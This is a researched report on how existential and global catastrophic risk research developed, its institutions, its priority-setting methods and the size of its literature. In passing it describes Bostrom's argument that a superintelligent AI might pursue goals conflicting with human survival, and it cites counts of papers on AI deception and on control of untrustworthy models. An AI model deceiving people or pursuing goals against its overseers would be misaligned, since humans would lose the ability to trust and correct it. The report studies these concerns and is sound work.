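# Existential Risk Research: How the Field Has Grown Since the Early 2000s and Whether It Can Guide Priorities

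## What is existential risk research, and what must it achieve to guide priorities?

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its usual subjects are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, large volcanic eruptions, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Philosophers did much of the early work, and researchers from many other disciplines have since joined them. Far more people, such as epidemiologists and climate scientists, study these hazards individually and never use the term "existential risk". The field itself consists of the researchers and organisations that explicitly treat existential or global catastrophic risk as a category.

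*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a website that Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute set up for its 2008 book of the same name, gives two reasons for treating such different hazards together. First, some of them share a mechanism. An asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and change the climate. Second, attention is scarce and prevention costs money, so somebody has to compare the risks. Helping to set priorities has therefore been part of the field's purpose since its early years.

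### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks into six categories by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person).

| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
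| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed even a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style regime as endurable global risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book for general readers by another Oxford philosopher, defines existential risks more briefly as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord describes three ways of losing that potential: extinction, a worldwide collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an irreversible dystopia. A new dark age that eventually ended would not qualify, however terrible.

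Under both definitions, the harm must be permanent. A large asteroid is the simplest example. Bostrom thought one would probably have to be more than 1 km across to kill everyone, and more likely between 3 and 10 km. He excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan because he thought it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential.

The third dimension in Bostrom's scheme is probability, by which he means the best subjective estimate available at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people then had reason to think the disaster could happen. Risk in this sense depends partly on what people know, so better knowledge can raise or lower it even when the hazard stays the same.

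Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes the term as commonly meaning the risk that a significant fraction of all humans will die, or that well-being will fall significantly on a global scale. Many researchers set the threshold at the death of 10% of people, so a pandemic that killed some 800 million people today and then died out would qualify. The 1918 influenza fell below that threshold. Even on the highest estimate, 100 million deaths, it killed 5.4% of the world's population, according to *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

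Existential catastrophes are a subset of global catastrophes. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, so extinction would be one too. The pandemic would not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A permanent world dictatorship might in principle arise with few deaths, but it would still count as a global catastrophe because of the lost well-being. Researchers still dispute exactly where to draw the lines, but most accept that the wider category contains the narrower one.

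### Expected value, and the people who reason with it

Interest in these risks commonly follows from an ethics of maximising expected value, write Baum and Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, in 2011. The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take two programmes, one that certainly saves 1,000 people and one that lowers the chance of a catastrophe with 800 million deaths by 1 in 100,000:

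- Certain rescue: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 lives
- Lower risk: 0.00001 × 800,000,000 = 8,000 lives

The second programme comes out eight times better, although it will very probably make no difference to anyone. The result also depends on the size of the risk reduction, which nobody can look up. If the true reduction is one in a million, the expected number of lives saved falls to 800 and the certain rescue is better. People have long disagreed about whether to act on such calculations when the inputs are so uncertain.

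Two bodies of thought have shaped how people in the field apply the arithmetic. The first is effective altruism, a movement Ord helped start, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Much of its early effort went to global poverty, and Ord worked on the ethics of global health before he turned to existential risk.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, and it strengthens the case for reducing existential risk. Ord notes that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, enough for millions of future generations. If a catastrophe would also prevent those generations from existing, someone who counts them must add them to the 800 million in the sum above, which makes the expected value of prevention enormous.

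Effective altruists need not be longtermists, and people can take the risks seriously without holding either view. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that governments should spend much more on prevention even if future generations do not matter at all, because billions of people now alive might die.

Expected values are very hard to calculate for whole problems, as opposed to single programmes. Many funders use a rougher test with three parts. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has directed over $5 billion in grants since 2014, defines them in *Cause Selection*. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little support the problem gets from others relative to its importance. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to progress.

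The test is an expected-value calculation in disguise. Written as fractions, the three parts multiply to give the good that one extra dollar does:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel. Suppose that solving a problem completely would save a million lives, that doubling the spending on it would solve 1% of it, and that the world spends $10 million a year on it. Another $10 million would then save 10,000 lives, at $1,000 each. If the world already spent $1 billion, the same 1% would cost another $1 billion, or $100,000 per life. This is one reason neglect counts in a problem's favour. Another is that the first people to work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities. But neglect can mislead, because some problems are neglected after competent people looked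 at them and found nothing useful to do.

Some of the three parts are also easier to measure than others. When GiveWell (2014), a charity evaluator, looked at global catastrophic risks as a general topic, it found a few small organisations with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year, which gave it a usable measure of neglect. It had much less evidence about importance, and said it lacked credible estimates of how likely the risks were.

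### Three decisions that need different evidence

A funder or government could use this research to decide whether to spend on existential risks at all, how to divide money among them, or which projects to fund for a given risk. *Doing Prioritization Better*, an essay on how effective altruists set priorities, draws a similar distinction between comparing causes and comparing interventions. Evidence that is good enough for one of these three decisions can be useless for another.

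A very rough estimate can be enough to decide whether to spend at all, because the benefit only has to clear some threshold. Suppose the programme that lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 costs $1 billion, or $125,000 per expected life saved. A government that would pay $10 million to save a life should fund it as long as researchers haven't overstated the effect by more than a factor of 80.

The margin depends on what else the money could buy. A donor who knows a health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would reject the same programme unless they also counted future generations. Few organisations attempt such comparisons. Marcus Davis writes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that decisions across causes often rest on intuition, theoretical argument or rough allocation between "buckets". In May 2026 his organisation, Rethink Priorities, launched a fund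 that splits donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks based on the organisation's own research.

Dividing money between risks is harder, because errors in either estimate affect the comparison. If researchers put one risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, and either figure could be ten times too high or too low, both risks might deserve money. But the estimates do not settle which risk is larger, because the first could be as low as 1 in 10,000 and the second as high as 1 in 1,000. The funder also has to know how much a dollar would reduce each risk.

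The value of averting one risk also depends on the other risks. An American Economic Association summary of work by the economists Martin and Pindyck describes a society that removes the threat of catastrophic climate change while considering an asteroid defence. With less background risk, the society should be willing to pay somewhat less for the defence, even though the asteroid risk is unchanged. In principle, then, a funder cannot rank the risks by valuing each one separately.

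A funder can sometimes choose between options without quantifying their risks. In GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, Seth Baum gives the example of nuclear power, which lowers the risk from climate change but may raise the risk of nuclear war by spreading weapons technology. If energy conservation and renewables are clearly better overall, a description of the two risks is enough to decide. If nuclear power might be the better option, someone has to quantify both risks and the effect of nuclear power on each.

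Choosing between projects that address the same risk requires the most precise evidence about cause and effect. The projects share the same stakes, so a funder can compare them without estimating the value of the future. The funder must still estimate how much each project, such as a telescope or a treaty campaign, would lower the probability of disaster. The differences may be small, and no one can observe the final result, because the catastrophe has never happened and the projects aim to prevent it.

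The reverse is true of much other charitable work. *Doing Prioritization Better* notes in its discussion that researchers cannot do a meaningful cost-effectiveness analysis of a cause as broad as "animals", but can study a particular intervention in empirical detail. Empirical studies of work on existential risks usually measure only an intermediate result, such as the number of dangerous asteroids that astronomers have found. Estimating how much that result lowers the chance of extinction requires modelling or judgement, and this step is short for asteroids but long for a treaty campaign.

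More research is not always worth funding. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) adapts a standard tool from decision analysis, the expected value of perfect information, which measures how much better a choice would be, on average, if the uncertainty disappeared. Barrett applies it to uncertainty about the size of a risk and about how well the countermeasures work. If a funder would make the same choice whatever the research found, the findings have no value for that choice.

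### Five tests of maturity

Donors and governments that plan to rely on a body of research have reason to want five things from it. These criteria were chosen for use in the sections that follow, and other people might reasonably choose different ones.

1. Shared concepts. Researchers who give a probability for "the same" risk should have the same event in mind. Sundaram and Mani contrast Ord's figure for volcanoes, 1 in 10,000 this century, with a figure of 1 in 6 that Mani published with a colleague in 2022. Ord's number is for an existential catastrophe and the other is for an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation. Much of the gap could come from that difference, and a reader who saw only the two numbers would not know it.
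2. Methods whose errors are known. Events that a method rates at 70% should happen about seven times in ten, as Baum puts it. Insurers can check their figures against thousands of car crashes. Nobody can do that with extinction, so researchers have to learn about their errors indirectly, for instance from near misses or from forecasts of lesser events. A method with large errors can still pass, as long as its users know how large they are.
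3. Results that accumulate and get corrected. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the likeliest route to extinction, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He offered the order as a starting point for discussion. In 2020 Ord gave the highest probability, about 1 in 10 over a century, to artificial intelligence that does not share human aims. A change like that is a good sign if evidence and criticism produced it, and a bad one if interest merely moved on.
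4. Independence from funders. Researchers should be able to reach a conclusion that their donors dislike and still keep their jobs. Money can also steer work without anyone leaning on a result. Baum writes that much of GCRI's funding was strictly for research, and that the institute therefore did less work with decision-makers than it wanted to.
5. A record of sound advice. Somebody should have acted on the field's recommendations, and the recommendations should look good in hindsight, given what people knew when they made them. Success is awkward to prove here, since a catastrophe that good advice prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen.

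A young field can pass some of these tests and fail others, and how much a failure matters depends on the decision being made. For example, researchers funded by a donor who favours one risk may be right that existential risks as a whole deserve money, but their ranking of that risk above the others would deserve more suspicion.

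## How did the study of human extinction become a field of its own?

Before about 2000, scientists who warned that humanity might die out usually focused on one cause, often one discovered or created in their own discipline. The field began when a few people began to study extinction from any cause. Institutes followed within a few years, and then funding. By the time Oxford closed the best-known institute in 2024, much of the work had moved elsewhere.

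### The precursors

Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bombs founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because they worried about the consequences of their work. Ten years later, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, mainly through radioactive fallout. Their manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings on nuclear arms that began in 1957.

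In the early 1980s some scientists began to fear the smoke from a nuclear war more than the fallout. They worried that soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight, causing harvests to fail around the world. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco called this "nuclear winter", and in 1983 he, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a model of it in *Science*. The idea drew partly on the work of Luis and Walter Alvarez, who had proposed in 1980 that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs in much the same way, by throwing dust into the stratosphere.

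Beard and Torres (2024), who both work in the field and tell its history in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, think these scientists relied on a rather simple picture of disaster, in which one shock leads through a short chain of causes to catastrophe. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) was an early exception. It used a computer model of the world to study how population, consumption, pollution and technology affect one another.

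The Canadian philosopher John Leslie came closer to the later field with *The End of the World* (1996), which discussed many possible causes of extinction together. Leslie also defended the "doomsday argument". Between 60 and 100 billion people have lived so far. If the final total is 200 billion, people alive today are near the middle of the sequence. If it is 100 trillion, they are among the first 0.1%, which would be surprising. Leslie concluded that people underestimate the chance of early extinction. Outsiders have mostly been sceptical, but the argument drew philosophers to the topic.

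### The founding years, 2002 to 2014

Bostrom was at Yale when he published *Existential Risks* in 2002, and Beard and Torres date the field from that paper. Earlier authors had mostly asked what could kill everyone. Bostrom asked what could permanently stop humanity from fulfilling its potential, and sorted the possibilities by how the story ends:

- Bangs: intelligent life that began on Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
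- Crunches: people survive but never develop into "posthumanity", meaning a species that technology has radically enhanced.
- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arises, but only a narrow and mostly undesirable one.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses nearly everything worth having.

Bostrom added a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", that altruists should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. Researchers on very different hazards could now say they were working on the same problem. But his framework relied on a contested view of humanity's proper future, since three of his four categories of existential risk make sense only to someone who wants posthumanity to happen.

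Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, brought the subject a much larger audience with *Our Final Century* (2003). He gave civilisation perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres think the figure has little scientific value, but they credit the book with attracting scholars as well as the public. Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, followed with *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle accelerators, global warming and bioterrorism. The question of how much to spend on prevention was therefore part of the field almost from the start.

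These were books and papers by people with other jobs. The main organisations came next.

| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom | April 2024 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, United States | 2011 | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | |
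| Future of Life Institute, United States | 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 2018 | Hilary Greaves | July 2025 |

The Future of Humanity Institute did something new by paying people a salary to think about such questions. James Martin, a computer entrepreneur turned futurist, had made a very large gift to Oxford, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). At first they did not spend most of their time on extinction. Their first big project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Sandberg, an early recruit, recalls in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that staff sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills.

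In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where AI was only one of several topics. Sandberg regards the conference as a milestone in forming an academic community. That year Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković also published an edited volume with the same title as the conference, which brought together specialists in asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology. They grouped the risks by cause into those from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts.

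Baum and Barrett came from a different background. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, they met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who assess risks of all kinds, and wanted their think tank to connect scholars with decision-makers in government and industry.

Most accounts date the Cambridge centre to 2012. Price is a philosopher, and Tallinn co-founded Skype. The first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been the Oxford institute's administrator. The centre gave the subject a second major university and a wider mix of disciplines. An influential 2018 paper by the centre's researchers had six authors, including an ecologist, a geneticist, a specialist in disaster law and a cosmologist.

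The Future of Life Institute's main early contribution was to bring AI researchers into the discussion. It organised conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, and gave research grants.

The field was still small. In an early survey, Open Philanthropy named seven organisations that explicitly worked to reduce global catastrophic risks in general, and described them as quite small.

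### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres divide the field's history up to 2020 into three waves, which differ in their definitions, values, classifications and methods. They do not mean that each wave replaced the one before.

The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Many early researchers combined this hope with total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. On that view, the size of the possible future matters enormously. In a 2003 paper Bostrom supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people:

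10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people = 10²³ people per century

Computers that simulated human minds would raise the figure to about 10³⁸. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will regard even a world war as minor compared with extinction. The same reasoning explains why the field's early members feared the technologies they most wanted. They listed hazards by cause, traced how each might lead to disaster and looked for a step at which it could be stopped.

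A longtermist wave followed as effective altruism grew after 2009. Its members did not have to be transhumanists. They ranked problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and assigned subjective probabilities to events that had never happened. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord redefined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Beard and Torres argue that this way of thinking led many effective altruists to put AI first because they thought extra money and people would achieve more there than in climate change or nuclear security, whether or not they believed AI was the most likely cause of catastrophe. Beard and Torres estimate that by 2020 a large portion of the field's scholars, and maybe a significant majority, were longtermist effective altruists.

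The systemic wave came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers look less at the initial shock and more at the society it hits. Three scholars of disaster law at the University of Copenhagen separate the hazard from humanity's vulnerability and exposure to it. A huge volcanic eruption is a hazard, and it becomes a global catastrophe if it dims sunlight over most of the world's farmland and people have no other way to feed themselves. A modest hazard could also do enormous damage to a fragile society, and a list of dramatic hazards would not include it. Researchers in this wave are also less inclined to agree on a single ethical theory, and many care more about people now alive than about how many people could live in the future.

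The waves overlap a great deal. Most of the early transhumanist researchers embraced effective altruism, and effective altruists helped to set up the Cambridge centre, which then became a base for systemic research. Baum founded his institute in 2011, when the longtermist wave was just beginning, and by 2014 he had co-written a paper linking catastrophic risk to planetary boundaries, the limits beyond which people may destabilise the Earth's environment. Cotton-Barratt contributed to the expected-value definition and also wrote a 2020 paper with two colleagues on how prevention, response and resilience can each stop a disaster from ending in extinction. The systemic wave's global modelling has a precedent in *The Limits to Growth*.

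Beard and Torres place themselves in the systemic wave, and Torres is a prominent critic of longtermism, so their history unsurprisingly moves towards their own position. The scheme is a good guide to what different researchers assume but a weaker chronology, since Rees and Posner wrote in the transhumanist years without being transhumanists, and funding after 2014 went mainly to longtermist work on AI.

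### AI moves to the centre

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general. The chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, which he published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and that people might get only one chance to set those goals correctly. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it.

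The Oxford institute had already begun to shift toward AI. It hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke at the institute's first AI conference in 2011. Many AI practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science. Sandberg writes that the institute's researchers responded by publishing at ordinary AI conferences, where specialists could judge their work. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started a second strand of research, on how governments and companies should manage AI. Large grants followed *Superintelligence*, and the institute reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

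Research on the wider subject continued. Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, a few weeks before Britain's first COVID lockdown. Sandberg calls it the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience, which is true only if Rees's book is excluded. Ord went further than Rees by giving separate probabilities for the main risks and explaining why he thought human-made risks were much larger than natural ones. Colleagues of his who worked on biological risks produced forecasts for several governments during the pandemic.

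In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It gave no argument or probability, so it is poor evidence about the size of the risk, but it is much better evidence that concern had spread to leading AI researchers and executives. Fifteen years earlier, the people who talked about extinction from AI were mostly philosophers and writers outside the AI industry.

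### Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In their closing statement, the institute's staff blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

They had plenty of stories to support this. They jokingly defined a unit of work, "the Oxford", as reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID forecasting project, told Ough that a donor had offered to pay for a worldwide version. The university's rules made the money too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and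 the expansion never happened. Every former employee Ough interviewed believed the faculty had meant the freezes to throttle the institute.

The university told Ough that it regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It also acknowledged the institute's contribution to the field. Bostrom says officials told him more specifically that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

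Several insiders also blame the institute itself. Sandberg writes that it invested too little in its relationship with the faculty and made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm. Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, saying he put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The institute and the faculty also had different aims. The faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while the institute employed more non-philosophers than philosophers and wanted ideas that would change what people did.

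Two scandals came after the freeze began in 2020, so neither can explain it. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruist causes, collapsed in a fraud. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email that asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says it also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The scandals may still have hurt the institute's chances of rescue, because staff were trying to move it, perhaps to the physics faculty, and for months Bostrom, its director, could not contact them.

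The Global Priorities Institute, which was under the same faculty as the older institute but produced more conventional academic work, closed too, at the end of July 2025. It had spent seven years studying how to do the most good, and its farewell notice gives no reason for the closure. In 2024, Ough had pointed out that it had survived, which seemed to support the view that the older institute had brought about its own end. Conventional papers evidently did not guarantee survival, although the two closures may have had quite different causes.

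### Where the people and the work went

Oxford lost two institutes, but most of their researchers continued their work. The Future of Humanity Institute's AI governance team had already left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By November 2024, according to Ough, Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which was also created with James Martin's money. Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a company that aims to build safe AI, and Sandberg had joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Other former staff had gone to AI companies, think tanks and governments.

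The field also has organisations that never depended on Oxford. Baum was still running the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in July 2026, and by then was writing about the loss of American democracy as well as nuclear war and runaway AI (Baum, 2026). The Cambridge centre still works on many hazards.

For the people who work in it, AI safety has mostly become a separate field. They have their own conferences and can build a career at an AI company without joining an existential risk institute. They can also test their ideas on existing systems, which nobody can do with a theory of extinction. Jan Leike, once a researcher at the Oxford institute, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. Companies use this method to make their products more helpful, whatever their views on extinction. Leike later led alignment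 research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

AI safety has only partly separated from existential risk research, because many safety researchers still give existential risk as their reason for doing the work. Others, such as engineers who test whether models deceive their users, have no need to consider other existential risks such as volcanic eruptions.

Sandberg would count this as success, because the Oxford institute usually took up a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible and then handed it over to others. But the handover leaves a gap for anyone setting priorities. AI companies have little reason to work out whether the next million dollars should go to AI safety, pandemic preparedness or food reserves, and the Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to make such choices, has closed.

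## How large is the field, and which risks remain understudied?

Funders looking for neglected problems need to know how much work already exists. Counts of papers on existential risk range from a few hundred to several thousand, depending on what they include. AI safety alone can add tens of thousands more.

### Mapping the literature

Jehn and colleagues have made the most detailed count. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for documents with the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where OpenAlex had it, the full text. The search returned 3,437 documents. Many were not about risks to humanity, because people also write about existential risks to an industry or a single patient.

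The researchers sorted the results by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite many of the same works. A shared reference counts for more if few other documents cite it. If four documents in the collection cite a work, it adds 1/4 to the strength of the link between any two of them, while a work that 200 documents cite adds 1/200. A program then grouped closely linked documents into clusters.

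Roughly half of the results dropped out because they shared too few references with the rest. The nine authors then read titles and abstracts and removed every cluster that most of them considered irrelevant, along with three small ones that held hardly any relevant documents. This left ten clusters containing 1,105 documents, just under a third of the original results.

| Cluster | What the documents mostly discuss |
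|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, ethics and methods |
| Artificial intelligence | How AI might cause a catastrophe, and replies that the danger is overstated |
| Climate change | How warming might lead to a global catastrophe, and the risks of emergency responses |
| Governance | International rules, especially for reflecting sunlight to cool the planet |
| Pandemics | Lessons from COVID-19 and earlier outbreaks |
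| Transhumanism | Whether to enhance people, for instance to make them more moral |
| Global resilience and food security | How to feed people after a disaster that blocks sunlight |
| Risk management and mitigation | Crises that spread between connected systems |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in how people think about disasters |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Engineered organisms, often with no direct link to catastrophe |

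The clusters reflect what authors cite, which doesn't always match their subject. Ord's *The Precipice* covers every major risk but is in the food security cluster. Most studies in the pandemics cluster use "existential risk" loosely, to mean something very bad. The map is therefore a better guide to which scholars cite each other than to how much they know about each hazard.

The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. A 15-fold rise over 13 years works out as follows:

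15^(1/13) ≈ 1.23

That is growth of about 23% a year, or a doubling roughly every three years and four months. But the starting point was tiny, and scholars only began using the term "global catastrophic risk" in 2008. Some of the growth must come from people who adopted the label for work they would have done anyway.

The field's output fell in 2020, although the total number of scientific papers worldwide did not. Only the pandemics cluster grew that year. Jehn and colleagues suggest that many researchers turned to COVID-19. Some wrote papers about it, which would explain that cluster's growth, and others may have helped outside academia, which would explain the overall drop. Life scientists similarly published many more papers on COVID-19 and fewer on everything else.

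### Who writes the papers

About a quarter of each year's publications are about AI, partly because many of the field's founders cared most about it, and climate change is a close second. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for around 60% of the publications. Sundaram and Mani got a similar figure, 64.8%, from a different database. In their sample, authors in South America contributed to 3.4% of the papers and authors in Africa to 1.1%. Sundaram and Mani knew of no institution in Asia or Africa that explicitly focuses on these risks.

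Around 75% of the authors are men, according to software that Jehn and colleagues used to guess gender from first names. The share is about 85% in the food security cluster, and only the pandemics and biotechnology clusters are close to evenly balanced. The ten most prolific authors are all men.

Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most. Denkenberger works with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. A small group of authors writes most of the food security papers, and the same is true to a lesser extent of the foundations cluster. If a handful of colleagues produce most of the estimates of how cheaply the world could feed itself in a nuclear winter, for example, few independent specialists are in a position to find their mistakes. The other clusters draw on many more authors, but many of them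 mention existential risk only in passing.

The field also has no journal of its own. *Futures* has published many of the field's papers, but nearly all of these belong to the foundations cluster. *AI & Society* is the equivalent journal for AI. A volcanologist and an AI researcher who both study existential risk may therefore never see each other's work.

Jehn and colleagues work in the field they review. Five of the nine are from ALLFED or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Open Philanthropy funded the review. They openly criticise the field as narrow, but they also conclude that it is "firmly established", and they decided themselves which documents belonged to it.

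### Other counts of the same literature

In *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020), Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues looked for work on existential risk whether or not it used the field's vocabulary. They searched for 29 phrases, including "doomsday", "human survival" and "end of the world", then asked volunteers to read the titles and abstracts. A paper qualified if it was explicitly about a risk that could kill about 10 million people or more, roughly 0.1% of humanity and far below the usual 10% threshold.

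| Database | Search | Documents found | Relevant after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, to 2024 | "existential risk" | 244 | No screening |
| Web of Science, to 2024 | "global catastrophic risk" | 76 | No screening |
| Scopus, to 2024 | "existential risk" | 455 | No screening |
| Scopus, to 2024 | "global catastrophic risk" | 131 | No screening |
| OpenAlex, to July 2024 | Either phrase | 3,437 | 1,105 |
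| Scopus, to August 2018 | 29 phrases | 12,635 | 2,313 of the 10,001 screened |

The first four rows come from Sundaram and Mani, who call their analysis crude. OpenAlex probably returned so many more documents because it can search the full text of many of them.

The volunteers often disagreed about which publications were relevant. At least two people read 5,961 of the publications. At least one reader judged 1,722 of these relevant, but two readers did so for only 628. The literature is therefore almost three times as large if a paper needs one vote rather than two. Readers agreed most often about biotechnology and less often about war, volcanoes and collapsing ecosystems. Shackelford and colleagues warn that the field could end up marginalising risks that seem less typical of it.

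They also trained a neural network on the volunteers' decisions so that it could identify relevant new papers. At its most inclusive setting, it found about 96% of the relevant papers, but three-quarters of its suggestions were irrelevant. The network saved the volunteers some reading, but they were still needed.

This bibliography suggests much slower growth. The trend line that Shackelford and colleagues fitted to the relevant papers rises by only about a third between 2010 and 2017, whereas growth of 23% a year would have more than quadrupled the number. The comparison is rough, because the line covers 40 years and would smooth out a late surge, and Jehn and colleagues think the two datasets show the same overall trend. Still, the difference is consistent with the suspicion that use of the label has grown faster than the research.

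Bostrom argued in 2013 that scholars neglected human extinction, suggesting that there were fewer publications on it than on dung beetles. Shackelford and colleagues reply that the literature is large and growing exponentially. That doesn't settle the matter, because they compared a broad search with a narrow one and did not count beetle papers, which have presumably also multiplied since 2013. Scopus has only 455 documents for "existential risk", so Bostrom's comparison may well still be literally true.

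Comparing the number of papers that mention "human extinction" with the number that mention dung beetles is no longer a good way to measure neglect, if it ever was. A scientist who models crop failures after a nuclear war is studying one of the likelier routes to extinction but may never use the phrase, whereas people who study dung beetles nearly always name them.

### AI safety papers and researchers

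Any search for the field's terms will miss most technical work on AI safety. Researchers discuss much of it on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which scholarly databases do not cover. Sundaram and Mani add that some work on existential risk circulates only as shared Google documents. Even researchers who publish at ordinary AI conferences have little reason to mention extinction in a paper about how a model stores facts.

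Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted those conference papers by using a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Their safety category covered research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, but not general work on reliability. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, more than doubling in a typical year, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. By contrast, the map of the existential risk literature includes perhaps 40 AI papers a year.

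Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from the whole period were mainly about deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy models, or biological weapons. Silva and Oduro conclude that researchers in the field hardly study the catastrophes they use to justify it. Their method exaggerates the gap because they assigned each paper only one main topic. A paper that examines a model's inner workings to detect deception would probably count as interpretability, the largest topic. The number of conference papers relevant to catastrophe therefore lies between 28 and 2,182, and narrowing that range requires deciding which general techniques would help prevent a catastrophe.

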